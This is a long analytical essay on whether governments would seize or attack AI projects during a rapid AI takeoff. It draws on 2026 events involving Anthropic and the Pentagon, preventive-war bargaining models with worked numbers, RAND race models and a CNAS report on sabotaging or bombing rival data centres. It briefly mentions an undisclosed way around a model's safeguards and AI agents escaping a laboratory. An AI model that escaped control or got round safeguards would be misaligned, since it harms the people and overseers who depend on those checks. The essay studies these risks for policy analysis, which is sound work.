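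The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once the Pentagon was running it. The majority still thought Anthropic could be labeled a supply chain risk because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Any company that trains its own model has this kind of influence over it. A government worried about that influence can stop using the model, as the Pentagon did, but if the model were strategically decisive, the government would have a strong reason to take over the training.

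Expelling Anthropic had a downside for the Pentagon, which was still interested in Claude Mythos, the company's model with advanced cybersecurity skills. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials pointed this out and argued that the Pentagon had reached its decision before doing the required review. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. A company can therefore fight its government for months and win part of the argument, but a takeoff might be over by then.

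### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government acted much faster in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off some users of Claude Fable 5, the company's newest public model, soon after launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer and announced this the same day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

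Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had received only verbal evidence, and it thought the technique revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blames the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Outsiders can't settle this without the government's evidence. But if Anthropic's account is right, the government was willing to pull a product used by millions of people because of a fairly minor flaw.

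The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) describes the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment, in which nobody had settled what role the government should have before a release.

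The case shows that the government can get a model withdrawn from sale within hours, but stopping a takeoff would require more. The order didn't ban research, and its wording allowed Anthropic's American employees to keep using both models. If a laboratory kept its best model for its own researchers, the government would have to discover the model, decide it was dangerous and order the laboratory to stop using it.

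The case also raises doubts about the government's expertise. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and other outside groups, for thousands of hours in total. Yet the order came only after the public was using the model. Officials may have learned something new in between, or those who tested the model may not have been the ones who decided to act. A government that struggled to judge a finished product would find it harder to judge whether research inside a laboratory was about to lead to a takeoff.

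### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The American government had many reasons to take closer control by the autumn of 2026, but it mostly left the companies in charge. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* notes that the government was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

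The companies and the administration set dates for some of these promises on 3 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have a committee of its board review its compliance. The government would not learn from any of these milestones how much of a company's research was being done by AI. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor.

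On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name doesn't limit the force to AI far beyond human level. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, which gives it until about the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the force must look for ways to strengthen the federal response using existing legal powers.

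The force is very different from Aschenbrenner's project. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it won't be a research laboratory, and Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in AI research. Like the companies, he wants development to continue. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he rejects a pause on more advanced models because other countries would carry on while the United States held back.

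The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Better protection against spies was one of the things Aschenbrenner wanted, and the task force moves the government towards it without taking over a laboratory. If the task force works, China will find it harder to see what American laboratories are doing.

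By early December 2026 the American government had blacklisted one laboratory and briefly blocked its best models, but it had not taken over any laboratory. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, because his deadline is a year or two away and he expected officials to move only when the technology frightened them. The strongest reason to doubt it seems to be that the administration wants the companies to win the race and has avoided slowing them down. That could change quickly if a company refused to share a decisive capability, or if a new president trusted the companies less.

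### What a takeover would change

If the government takes control in time, a takeoff by a lone company becomes less likely. To succeed, the company would have to hide its progress from officials who can enter its facilities, or persuade them to leave it alone. But a small group could still end up with superintelligence if a president and a few advisers controlled the project and kept Congress and the courts out of it.

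A foreign rival would see a state project as more dangerous than a private one, because a state has a military that could use superintelligence at once, while a company has no army and mostly wants customers. The rival may see a project as state-run even before the government formally takes it over. Beijing, for example, may already see an American AI programme coordinated by the head of US intelligence as a state project, even though companies still own the laboratories.

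That extra alarm won't necessarily make intervention more likely. Suppose that, compared with the invented chances in the first section, government secrecy lowers the rival's chance of noticing the takeoff from 0.8 to 0.7, and state control raises its chance of judging the threat grave enough from 0.6 to 0.9. Its chance of overcoming its fear of retaliation might also fall from 0.4 to 0.3, because bombing a government project is more clearly an act of war than bombing a company. The chance that the rival is alarmed then rises from 48% to 63%, but the chance that it acts stays at about 19%.

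State control also gives the rival someone to bargain with. A government that runs the project can promise to slow it down and enforce that promise. If a private company runs it, the rival must rely on the company's government being able and willing to intervene.

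## Why a state might attack before a rival pulls ahead

A government that controls an AI project can promise its rivals that it will slow down, share the results or leave them in peace. But once the project succeeds, the rivals may no longer be able to punish the government for breaking its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it gives a state a reason to attack even when both sides would be better off with a deal.

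### Why a deal may not hold

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the standard account, starts from the puzzle that wars happen even though there should nearly always be a deal that both sides prefer, since a deal avoids the losses of fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in a war. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so any split that gives each side more than 30 is better for both.

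Fearon found two convincing reasons why states might miss such a deal. First, they may hide how strong or determined they are and bluff to get better terms, which is easy to imagine when outsiders can't see into a laboratory. Second, they may be unable to rely on a deal even if they agree about who is stronger. A state that will be much stronger next year can promise an even split today, but it will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and no world government can hold it to its promise. The other state may therefore prefer to fight while its odds are still even.

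In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. An American president could sincerely intend to leave China alone after a takeoff, but he or his successor would still be tempted to use the new leverage in every later dispute over trade or Taiwan.

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that superintelligence makes this problem unusually severe, because a country that developed it alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage and could then break its treaties without fear of punishment.

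Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria would have had no way to enforce the promise once Russia was stronger. The Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that the preventive motive alone caused the war, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk one. A rival facing a takeoff might likewise start with sabotage or another step short of war, and accept a higher risk of escalation than it normally would.

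*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when a shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If war would destroy a share *d* of everything at stake, a state that cares nearly as much about the future as the present will fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the stake, and no fall is large enough if war would destroy half or more. On this reasoning, a state would never choose a war that was certain to go nuclear, but it might choose one that would probably stay conventional.

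Powell found that the same mechanism explains pre-emptive attacks. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives the other side a chance to do so, which would amount to a sudden loss of power. For example, a rival that has secretly broken into a laboratory's network may lose its access any day, so it has a reason to use that access soon, whatever it thinks about the long-term balance of power.

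### A worked example

The following model simplifies Fearon's and uses invented numbers. The rival is the declining state and the leader is the rising one. They divide a stake, such as influence over world affairs. The stake is worth 1 in the present period and W in all later periods combined. If they fight, the winner takes the stake for good. The rival's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 after the takeoff. War causes the rival a loss of c whenever it happens, and attacking now adds a risk r of a nuclear loss L.

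War now is worth p1(1 + W) − c − rL to the rival. To keep the peace, the leader can give it at most the whole stake for the present period, which is worth 1. Later the leader will leave it only what it could expect to get by fighting, p2W − c. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p2W − c, and attacking pays if

W(p1 − p2) > (1 − p1) + rL.

The left side is what the rival loses by waiting until its odds are worse. The right side combines the most it can gain this period by keeping the peace with the expected nuclear loss.

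Let W = 10, p1 = 0.5, p2 = 0.1 and L = 100, which makes a nuclear war about nine times as bad for the rival as losing the whole stake. The left side is 4 and the right side is 0.5 + 100r, so attacking is the better choice only if the nuclear risk, r, is below 3.5%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Attacking pays if the nuclear risk is below |
|---|---|
| The rival's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 3.5% |
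| It falls only to 0.3 | 1.5% |
| It falls only to 0.45 | Never pays |
| The future counts twice as much (W = 20) | 7.5% |
| Nuclear war is ten times worse (L = 1,000) | 0.35% |
| The takeoff has only a one-in-seven chance of being real | 0.07% |

The last row uses the earlier example in which only one alarm in seven was right. If the alarm is false, the rival's chance of winning stays at 0.5. Doubt about whether the takeoff is real lowers the acceptable nuclear risk by a factor of about 50.

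The size of the expected shift matters just as much. In the 2025 Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon argued that AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact. A government that agreed with him might expect its position to weaken only a little, and would then have almost no reason to attack.

These thresholds also assume that the leader offers the whole stake, which a real leader would hardly do, even for a short time. If it offered only half, attacking would be worthwhile at a nuclear risk of up to 4% in the first row, and up to 0.5% even if the rival's chance fell only to 0.45.

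The ordinary cost of war, c, has dropped out of the condition because the rival loses that amount whether or not it attacks. If it stays at peace, the leader can later demand concessions worth as much as the war would have cost. (Powell's declining state can keep what peace saves, which is why the cost of war matters in his calculation.) But the leader can't take more than the whole stake. With p2 = 0.1, the later stake is worth only 1, before subtracting c, to a rival that fights for it, so any part of c above 1 counts against attacking. At c = 3, the threshold in the first row falls from 3.5% to 1.5%, and at c = 4.5 attacking is never worthwhile.

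### What the model leaves out

Most importantly, the model omits the possibility that an attack is indecisive. In the model, the winner of a war keeps the stake for good, but a missile strike on a few data centres wouldn't decide the contest between the United States and China. The strike might miss the computers that matter, or the leading state might replace the ones it lost.

Suppose the ten later periods count equally and an attack keeps the odds even for only two of them. The rival then has half the stake for three periods, including the present one, and a tenth of it for the other eight, or 2.3 in all. Subtracting c for the attack and c again for the concessions the rival makes once the leader has recovered leaves 2.3 − 2c. Peace is worth 2 − c. Attacking therefore gains the rival at most 0.3 − c, even with no nuclear risk, so it is worse than peace if c is a third of one period's stake.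 An attack that only delays the leader is worth far less than one that stops it, unless the rival can use the delay to catch up.

The model also represents each state as a single person. Powell shows that a governing faction may choose a war that would be bad for its country if winning would help the faction stay in power. The leaders of a one-party state might worry more about a foreign superintelligence that could help overthrow them than about their country's share of world influence, and they might accept a nuclear risk that their citizens would not. But leaders who expect a failed war to end their careers may be more cautious than the model implies.

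It also does not allow the leader to react. A leader that expects an attack can move its computers underground, spread them across several sites or place them in allied territory. Each of these steps makes a later attack less likely to work, which gives the rival another reason to hurry.

### Attacking on suspicion

In Fearon's and Powell's basic models, power shifts on its own, as it does when one economy grows faster than another. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter it. If the investment is hard to see, a state may try to complete it in secret and reveal it only once it is done. Its adversaries know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

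Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. The threat of an effective attack deters most states from arming, so a larger share of those that still look suspicious are not arming. If AI sabotage became easy and reliable, governments might often use it against projects that posed no threat.

A secret software explosion fits this theory well because it could produce a large shift in power before outsiders noticed. But laboratories make their models better at research and coding in order to sell them, so a country can gain military power without anyone deciding to arm, unlike with a weapons programme. A government threatened over its AI would have to give up much of its expected economic growth to comply. It therefore has more reason to resist or cheat than a government told not to build a bomb, which has few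 other uses.

### Attacks by the state that is ahead

The attacker discussed so far has been the state that is falling behind, but a state that is ahead might also attack. In the RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a preventive attack was more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

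A state with a monopoly on AGI also has a reason to attack, since it would lose its advantage if a rival caught up. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.9 today but only 0.5 once the other side has its own AGI. With the other numbers unchanged, attacking is worthwhile for the leader if the nuclear risk is below 3.9%, slightly more than the 3.5% in the first row of the table. The risk itself probably differs more than this threshold does, because AGI might help the leader find its enemy's laboratories, break into them and protect itself from retaliation. The leader would also know from its own experience what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast.

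Still, a leader whose research is already running ten times as fast as its rival's can keep its monopoly without attacking, just by continuing that research. An attack makes most sense if progress has slowed, or if the rival is about to steal or rediscover whatever put the leader ahead.

An attack by the leader would protect a unilateral takeoff from competition, so not every possible AI war would count as intervention against one. If a rival expects the leader to bomb its laboratories when it is close to catching up, it has less to gain from trying and more reason to act early or hide its work.

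Burdette and Demelash, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, think a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantage, that the change will be rapid, and that whoever develops it first will keep the gains. In the worked example, lasting gains mean a larger W, and a decisive military advantage means a lower p2. Rapid change leaves less time to try anything else. Leaders would have to hold all four beliefs at once, a demanding condition that fits the low overall probability.

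Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing officials that AI may become very powerful helps them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack, because that decision depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on its actual capabilities.

### RAND's models of the race

RAND researchers have also modelled the earlier decision to race. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a steady pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If only one country accelerates, the steady one still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, the added danger of a catastrophe reduces what both can expect to gain.

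Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than the shared danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both went steadily. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. The table shows what one country can expect with these values.

| Shared danger | Own choice | If the other goes steadily | If the other accelerates |
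|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Steady | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a shared danger of 3, a country that trusts the other to go steadily does best by going steadily too. But if it expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate as well, because that gives it a payoff of 3 rather than 1. So agreeing on the danger is not enough to keep both countries going steadily, and each needs some way to check what the other is doing.

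Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to maintain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the returns earned before AGI then count for more. In the example with a shared danger of 1, suppose that a country earns 0.2 more per round before AGI by going steadily than by accelerating alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about one in six. The model keeps this chance constant, but it would presumably rise as AGI approached. An agreement that worked while AGI looked distant could then collapse just as rivals began to worry about a takeoff.

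Those countries can only choose how fast to go, but in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in the basic game both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Root found that cooperation could emerge once the players took account of growing risks to both, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

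Repeated play can help cooperation in one model but makes things worse in the other. Fearon suggests a possible reason. Repetition normally helps because a player who is cheated can punish the cheater next time, but this fails if the first betrayal can eliminate the victim. He compared the situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. By this reasoning, repetition is less likely to support cooperation in a race whose winner gains a decisive strategic advantage than in one whose loser can recover.

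These models can't show how likely an attack is, because their results depend on payoffs that nobody can measure. They are more useful for showing which beliefs would have to change to make an attack less likely. A government that thinks superintelligence is dangerous to its owner has less reason to race or to fear that its rival will profit from winning.

### Alternatives to attack

A rival would compare an attack with its best alternative, which is seldom to do nothing. Copying the leader is the easiest option. Rivals can read published research, hire the leader's former employees and train their own models on the outputs of the leader's public models, which is called distillation. Abraham and colleagues note that a large enough advantage for the country in second place would change their game entirely. In the worked example, if copying kept the rival's later chance of winning at 0.3 instead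 of 0.1, the nuclear risk it would accept in attacking would fall from 3.5% to 1.5%. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so it fails if the leader stops releasing its best ones.

Theft would then be more useful. In the earlier example, a leader that started four months ahead and sped up its research tenfold gained a lead worth 40 months of progress at the old pace. Suppose its rival steals a month-old model and has enough chips to use it equally well. The lead shrinks to ten months' worth. That is still a large lead, but the rival can steal again. Theft also suits a software explosion better than other kinds of takeoff, because the most valuable discoveries fit in a few files. The main limit is computing power, since a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would fall behind again even with the same model.

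Racing faster would take longer to work than an attack, because new data centres and power stations take a long time to build. It may also be expensive to sustain. Powell describes a separate reason for war, which is that a state may decide that one attempt to remove a threat would cost less than paying to deter it for ever. A rival that had to match the leader's AI spending every year might reach that conclusion. And if Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolists, a rival that nearly catches up could provoke the attack it was trying to avoid.

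A rival could also prepare to live with the leader's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever wins the race. China could do much the same by hardening its networks and putting more missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. This would threaten the leader less than an attack on its laboratories, but it would take years and would only help if superintelligence couldn't overcome the new defences.

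Bargaining faces the commitment problem again, unless the leader gives up some of its future power in advance. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to do this to avoid an attack, and that European powers which gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. An AI leader could hand over a copy of its best model or a share of its computing power. It couldn't take the copy back, so the rival wouldn't need to trust a promise about the future. But if the leader's research was moving fast, the copy would soon be out of date, and the leader would have to keep sharing. It would also have to accept a stronger rival, which might be hard to explain to its voters.

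*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests other ways to make promises credible. Better lie detection might show whether leaders intend to keep their treaties, although it couldn't bind their successors. Developers could also train the superintelligence to refuse to help its own country disempower other countries. The rival would then have to verify the training and make sure the leading country had no second model without that restriction.

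States might be able to negotiate some restraint without solving the whole problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND author, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. It argues that there is no clear threshold at which a state should attack. If AI improves step by step, that state can always wait for one more model and try theft or talks in the meantime.

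Attacking also spoils most of the other options. A spy who wipes a laboratory's files probably couldn't steal from it again, and missiles would end any talks and probably most trade in chips. So a rival has good reason to try everything else first, but doing that uses up the time in which an attack could still work.

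## How governments see the AI race, and how officials act in exercises

A rival that has tried everything else will attack only if its leaders believe that losing the race would be a disaster. In Burdette and Demelash's view, the beliefs most likely to lead to a preventive attack include that AGI will come fast and that it will bring a lasting military advantage. The public record suggests that China's leaders hold few of these beliefs. American officials seem to hold more of them, but have mostly concluded that the United States should move faster.

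### What Beijing wants from AI

Kyle Chan told a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He said they want a general-purpose technology that will improve factories, hospitals, scientific research and public services, and have set up national programmes to spread it. Xi Jinping similarly called for AI development oriented towards applications at a Politburo study session in April 2025.

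China's spending fits this description. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, and the four biggest American builders of data centres planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition were only about computing power and a race to AGI.

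Chan attributes China's approach partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. That shortage is a reason to be careful about taking China's stated goals at face value, since a government that can't win a race to AGI has good reason to say that it is pursuing something else. Chan compares China's effort to build its own chip industry to the Manhattan Project. If the effort succeeds, Beijing could become more interested in AGI than it is now. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already say that they are trying to build it.

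Beijing's advisers also doubt that AGI is close. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most influential advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The two researchers found no sign of a Manhattan-style project for AGI in China and thought it unclear whether the country's top leaders considered AGI desirable. They saw the race to AGI as mainly between American companies, which used the prospect of a Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

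Work on applications can also be work toward AGI, though. *American Affairs* describes a Chinese school of thought called embodied AI, whose supporters tend to believe that larger language models won't lead to AGI. They expect to reach it through robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. An American analyst who saw a robot factory as proof that China had no interest in AGI could therefore be wrong. But according to *American Affairs*, the most influential Chinese view is still that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity.

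*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a less definite conclusion than Chan does. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He concludes that the best description is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI development as it does Silicon Valley's, and it might never do so.

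All this evidence is about whether China wants AGI, but a government with little interest in building AGI can still fear someone else's. The same doubts would weaken that fear, though. Officials who think that language models can't lead to AGI may dismiss reports of an American takeoff as advertising. In the invented example from the first section, the rival had a 60% chance of judging the threat grave enough to act. If scepticism halved that chance, the chance that the rival acts would fall from about 19% to 10%, and the chance that it succeeds would fall to 5%.

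Such scepticism can disappear quickly. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project limited resources during the war, although his spies had told him a great deal about the American project. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put a special committee in charge of the Soviet project and gave it almost everything it asked for. He still had time to change course because the race lasted another four years, but a rival that waits for an equally clear demonstration of superintelligence may change its mind after the warning window has closed.

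### What Washington wants from the race

American policy documents describe AI as a contest that one country will win. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) summarizes the premise of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI action plan as the belief that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. The essay calls that premise misleading because the United States and China are heading for different kinds of AI leadership.

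A government that seeks dominance in AI is not necessarily seeking superintelligence. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two AI races with China, and that people understood the race for commercial dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the Trump administration was more sceptical of AGI than the Biden administration had been, and more interested in keeping American chips and models in use around the world. Trump's order that agencies call all AI "super intelligence" makes it harder to tell from official language what the government expects.

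A government that believes in a winner-takes-all race has a reason to intervene against a rival that pulls ahead. But for a country that is already ahead, the belief is mainly a reason to move fast. The United States has also tried to slow China with export controls on chips, and Chan thinks these have worked in the short term. But they may help China in the long term, because they have pushed it to build its own supply chain.

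### The CNAS report and the bombing of data centres

The most explicit recent discussion of stopping a rival's AGI is in Stokes's report, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. It makes no forecast of whether AGI will arrive. It assumes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, and asks what Washington and Beijing would then have to decide in four phases:

| Phase | Would intervention still prevent a monopoly? |
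|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Yes, but it is unclear whom to stop and when |
| One state is on the cusp of AGI | Yes, if the other state recognizes the moment |
| One state has AGI and the other doesn't | No, but it might end the monopoly |
| Both states have AGI | There is no monopoly left to prevent |

The second column is an inference from the argument so far, not part of the report. CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government that planned to strike when its rival was on the verge of AGI might never be sure that the time had come.

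Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and later political effects. He doesn't assume that the winner of the race would dominate the world. A state with AGI would still have to use it to gain wealth, power or influence more efficiently than the alternatives would, and it might fail. Someone who accepts this has less reason to start a war over AGI than someone who expects the winner to dominate.

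Even so, he wants the United States to prepare, and two of his nine recommendations directly concern intervention. He says the government should run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and better tracking of the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced models.

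The possible measures run from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report on what a "laggard state" could do, including sabotage by cyberattack or by agents inside a facility. Stokes thought cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* (Dir.bg), he reasoned that states already treat such attacks to some extent as normal practice below the threshold of war. He called bombing the most dangerous option and noted that it would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

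Much of the press presented this list as a proposal. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes its headline to Stokes, although it also quotes his warning about escalation. TechRadar and Wilkins both say the report treats AGI as inevitable, when it only assumes AGI for the sake of the analysis. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, then repeated the story, noting that no incident had occurred.

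观察者网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from a Shanghai news site, reports that the list does include preventive strikes before China has AGI. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start identifying the intelligence they would need to justify such measures. His proposal goes beyond an academic exercise but is still far from a decision to attack. William Hartung, an American arms analyst quoted in the same article, said striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

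China's state-run Global Times replied that talk of attacking civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and that China would not let "this fantasy succeed". It emphasized CNAS's closeness to the government and thought such ideas might become official policy, since one of the think tank's founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. The newspaper also called the proposed attack "preemptive", which would imply that China was about to strike. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) used the Chinese word for "preventive", which fits the proposal better, and conceded that a think-tank report is not a US government decision.

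Both replies discuss possible American strikes on China. Neither mentions that China might strike an American laboratory, though a government considering this would be unlikely to tell a newspaper. But Stokes's options apply to whichever country is behind. His report cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States leads by some months, so China is more likely to need them. Chinese planners who had never thought about attacking data centres have now seen an American discuss it in public, and may also decide to move or harden their own.

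### Talks between the two governments

Both governments also treat AI as something to negotiate about. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, argues that the most serious risks cross borders and that China has repeatedly shown that it is open to talks on AI safety. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Few observers expected much from these talks. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Before the next summit, Stokes said that, at best, both sides would find the talks constructive.

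The September summit in Washington produced slightly more than that. Axios reported that the two countries had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names fits the pattern described above, in which Americans talk about superintelligence and Chinese officials talk about AI, though it matters little in itself.

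An incident channel between governments could prevent some wars. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese network, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation from Washington could ease tensions. The channel would help less in a secret takeoff, because a government that wanted to finish the project would use it to give false reassurance. Its rival would know this and might not believe even an honest denial. Each side could use the channel to make demands, but neither could check the other's answers without some way to inspect its laboratories.

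The day after Washington announced the dialogue, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Clayton's rejection of a pause in October and the Justice Department's new task force in November were consistent with that position. In the months after the summit, the American government was willing to discuss AI with its main rival but not to slow its own development. If Chinese leaders feared an American takeoff, this gave them little reason to feel reassured.

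### Russia and the middle powers

In September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", which is one of the beliefs that could lead a state to intervene. He added that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. Russia has little chance of winning the race but has a very large nuclear arsenal, so a Russian government that took Putin's remark literally would have a stronger motive to stop the leader than to compete with it. However, one speech to students is weak evidence that the government does take it literally.

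European governments have shown limited awareness of how fast the most advanced AI is improving, and European companies' models are about 6 to 12 months behind. These governments would probably learn of a takeoff from the United States or the news. They have some peaceful leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need. Withholding those machines would not affect chips that a laboratory already owns.

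Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members are all nuclear powers, on 23 September 2026. The Associated Press reported them as saying that AI could be a risk to everyone. Such a warning gives governments a reason to regulate AI together, but they would have a reason to act against one another if they feared that one country was about to dominate the rest.

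Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf with missiles during its conflict with the United States, according to TechRadar. This shows that a middle power already at war will target data centres, but not that a country at peace would start a war over what an AI laboratory might develop.

### RAND's exercises

It is hard to tell from public statements what officials would do in a crisis, so researchers have put people in simulated ones. Each session of RAND's "Day After AGI" series imitates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior American officials who advise the president on national security. The players get a scenario that is both an urgent crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present courses of action, and the group recommends a response.

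*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a takeoff. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

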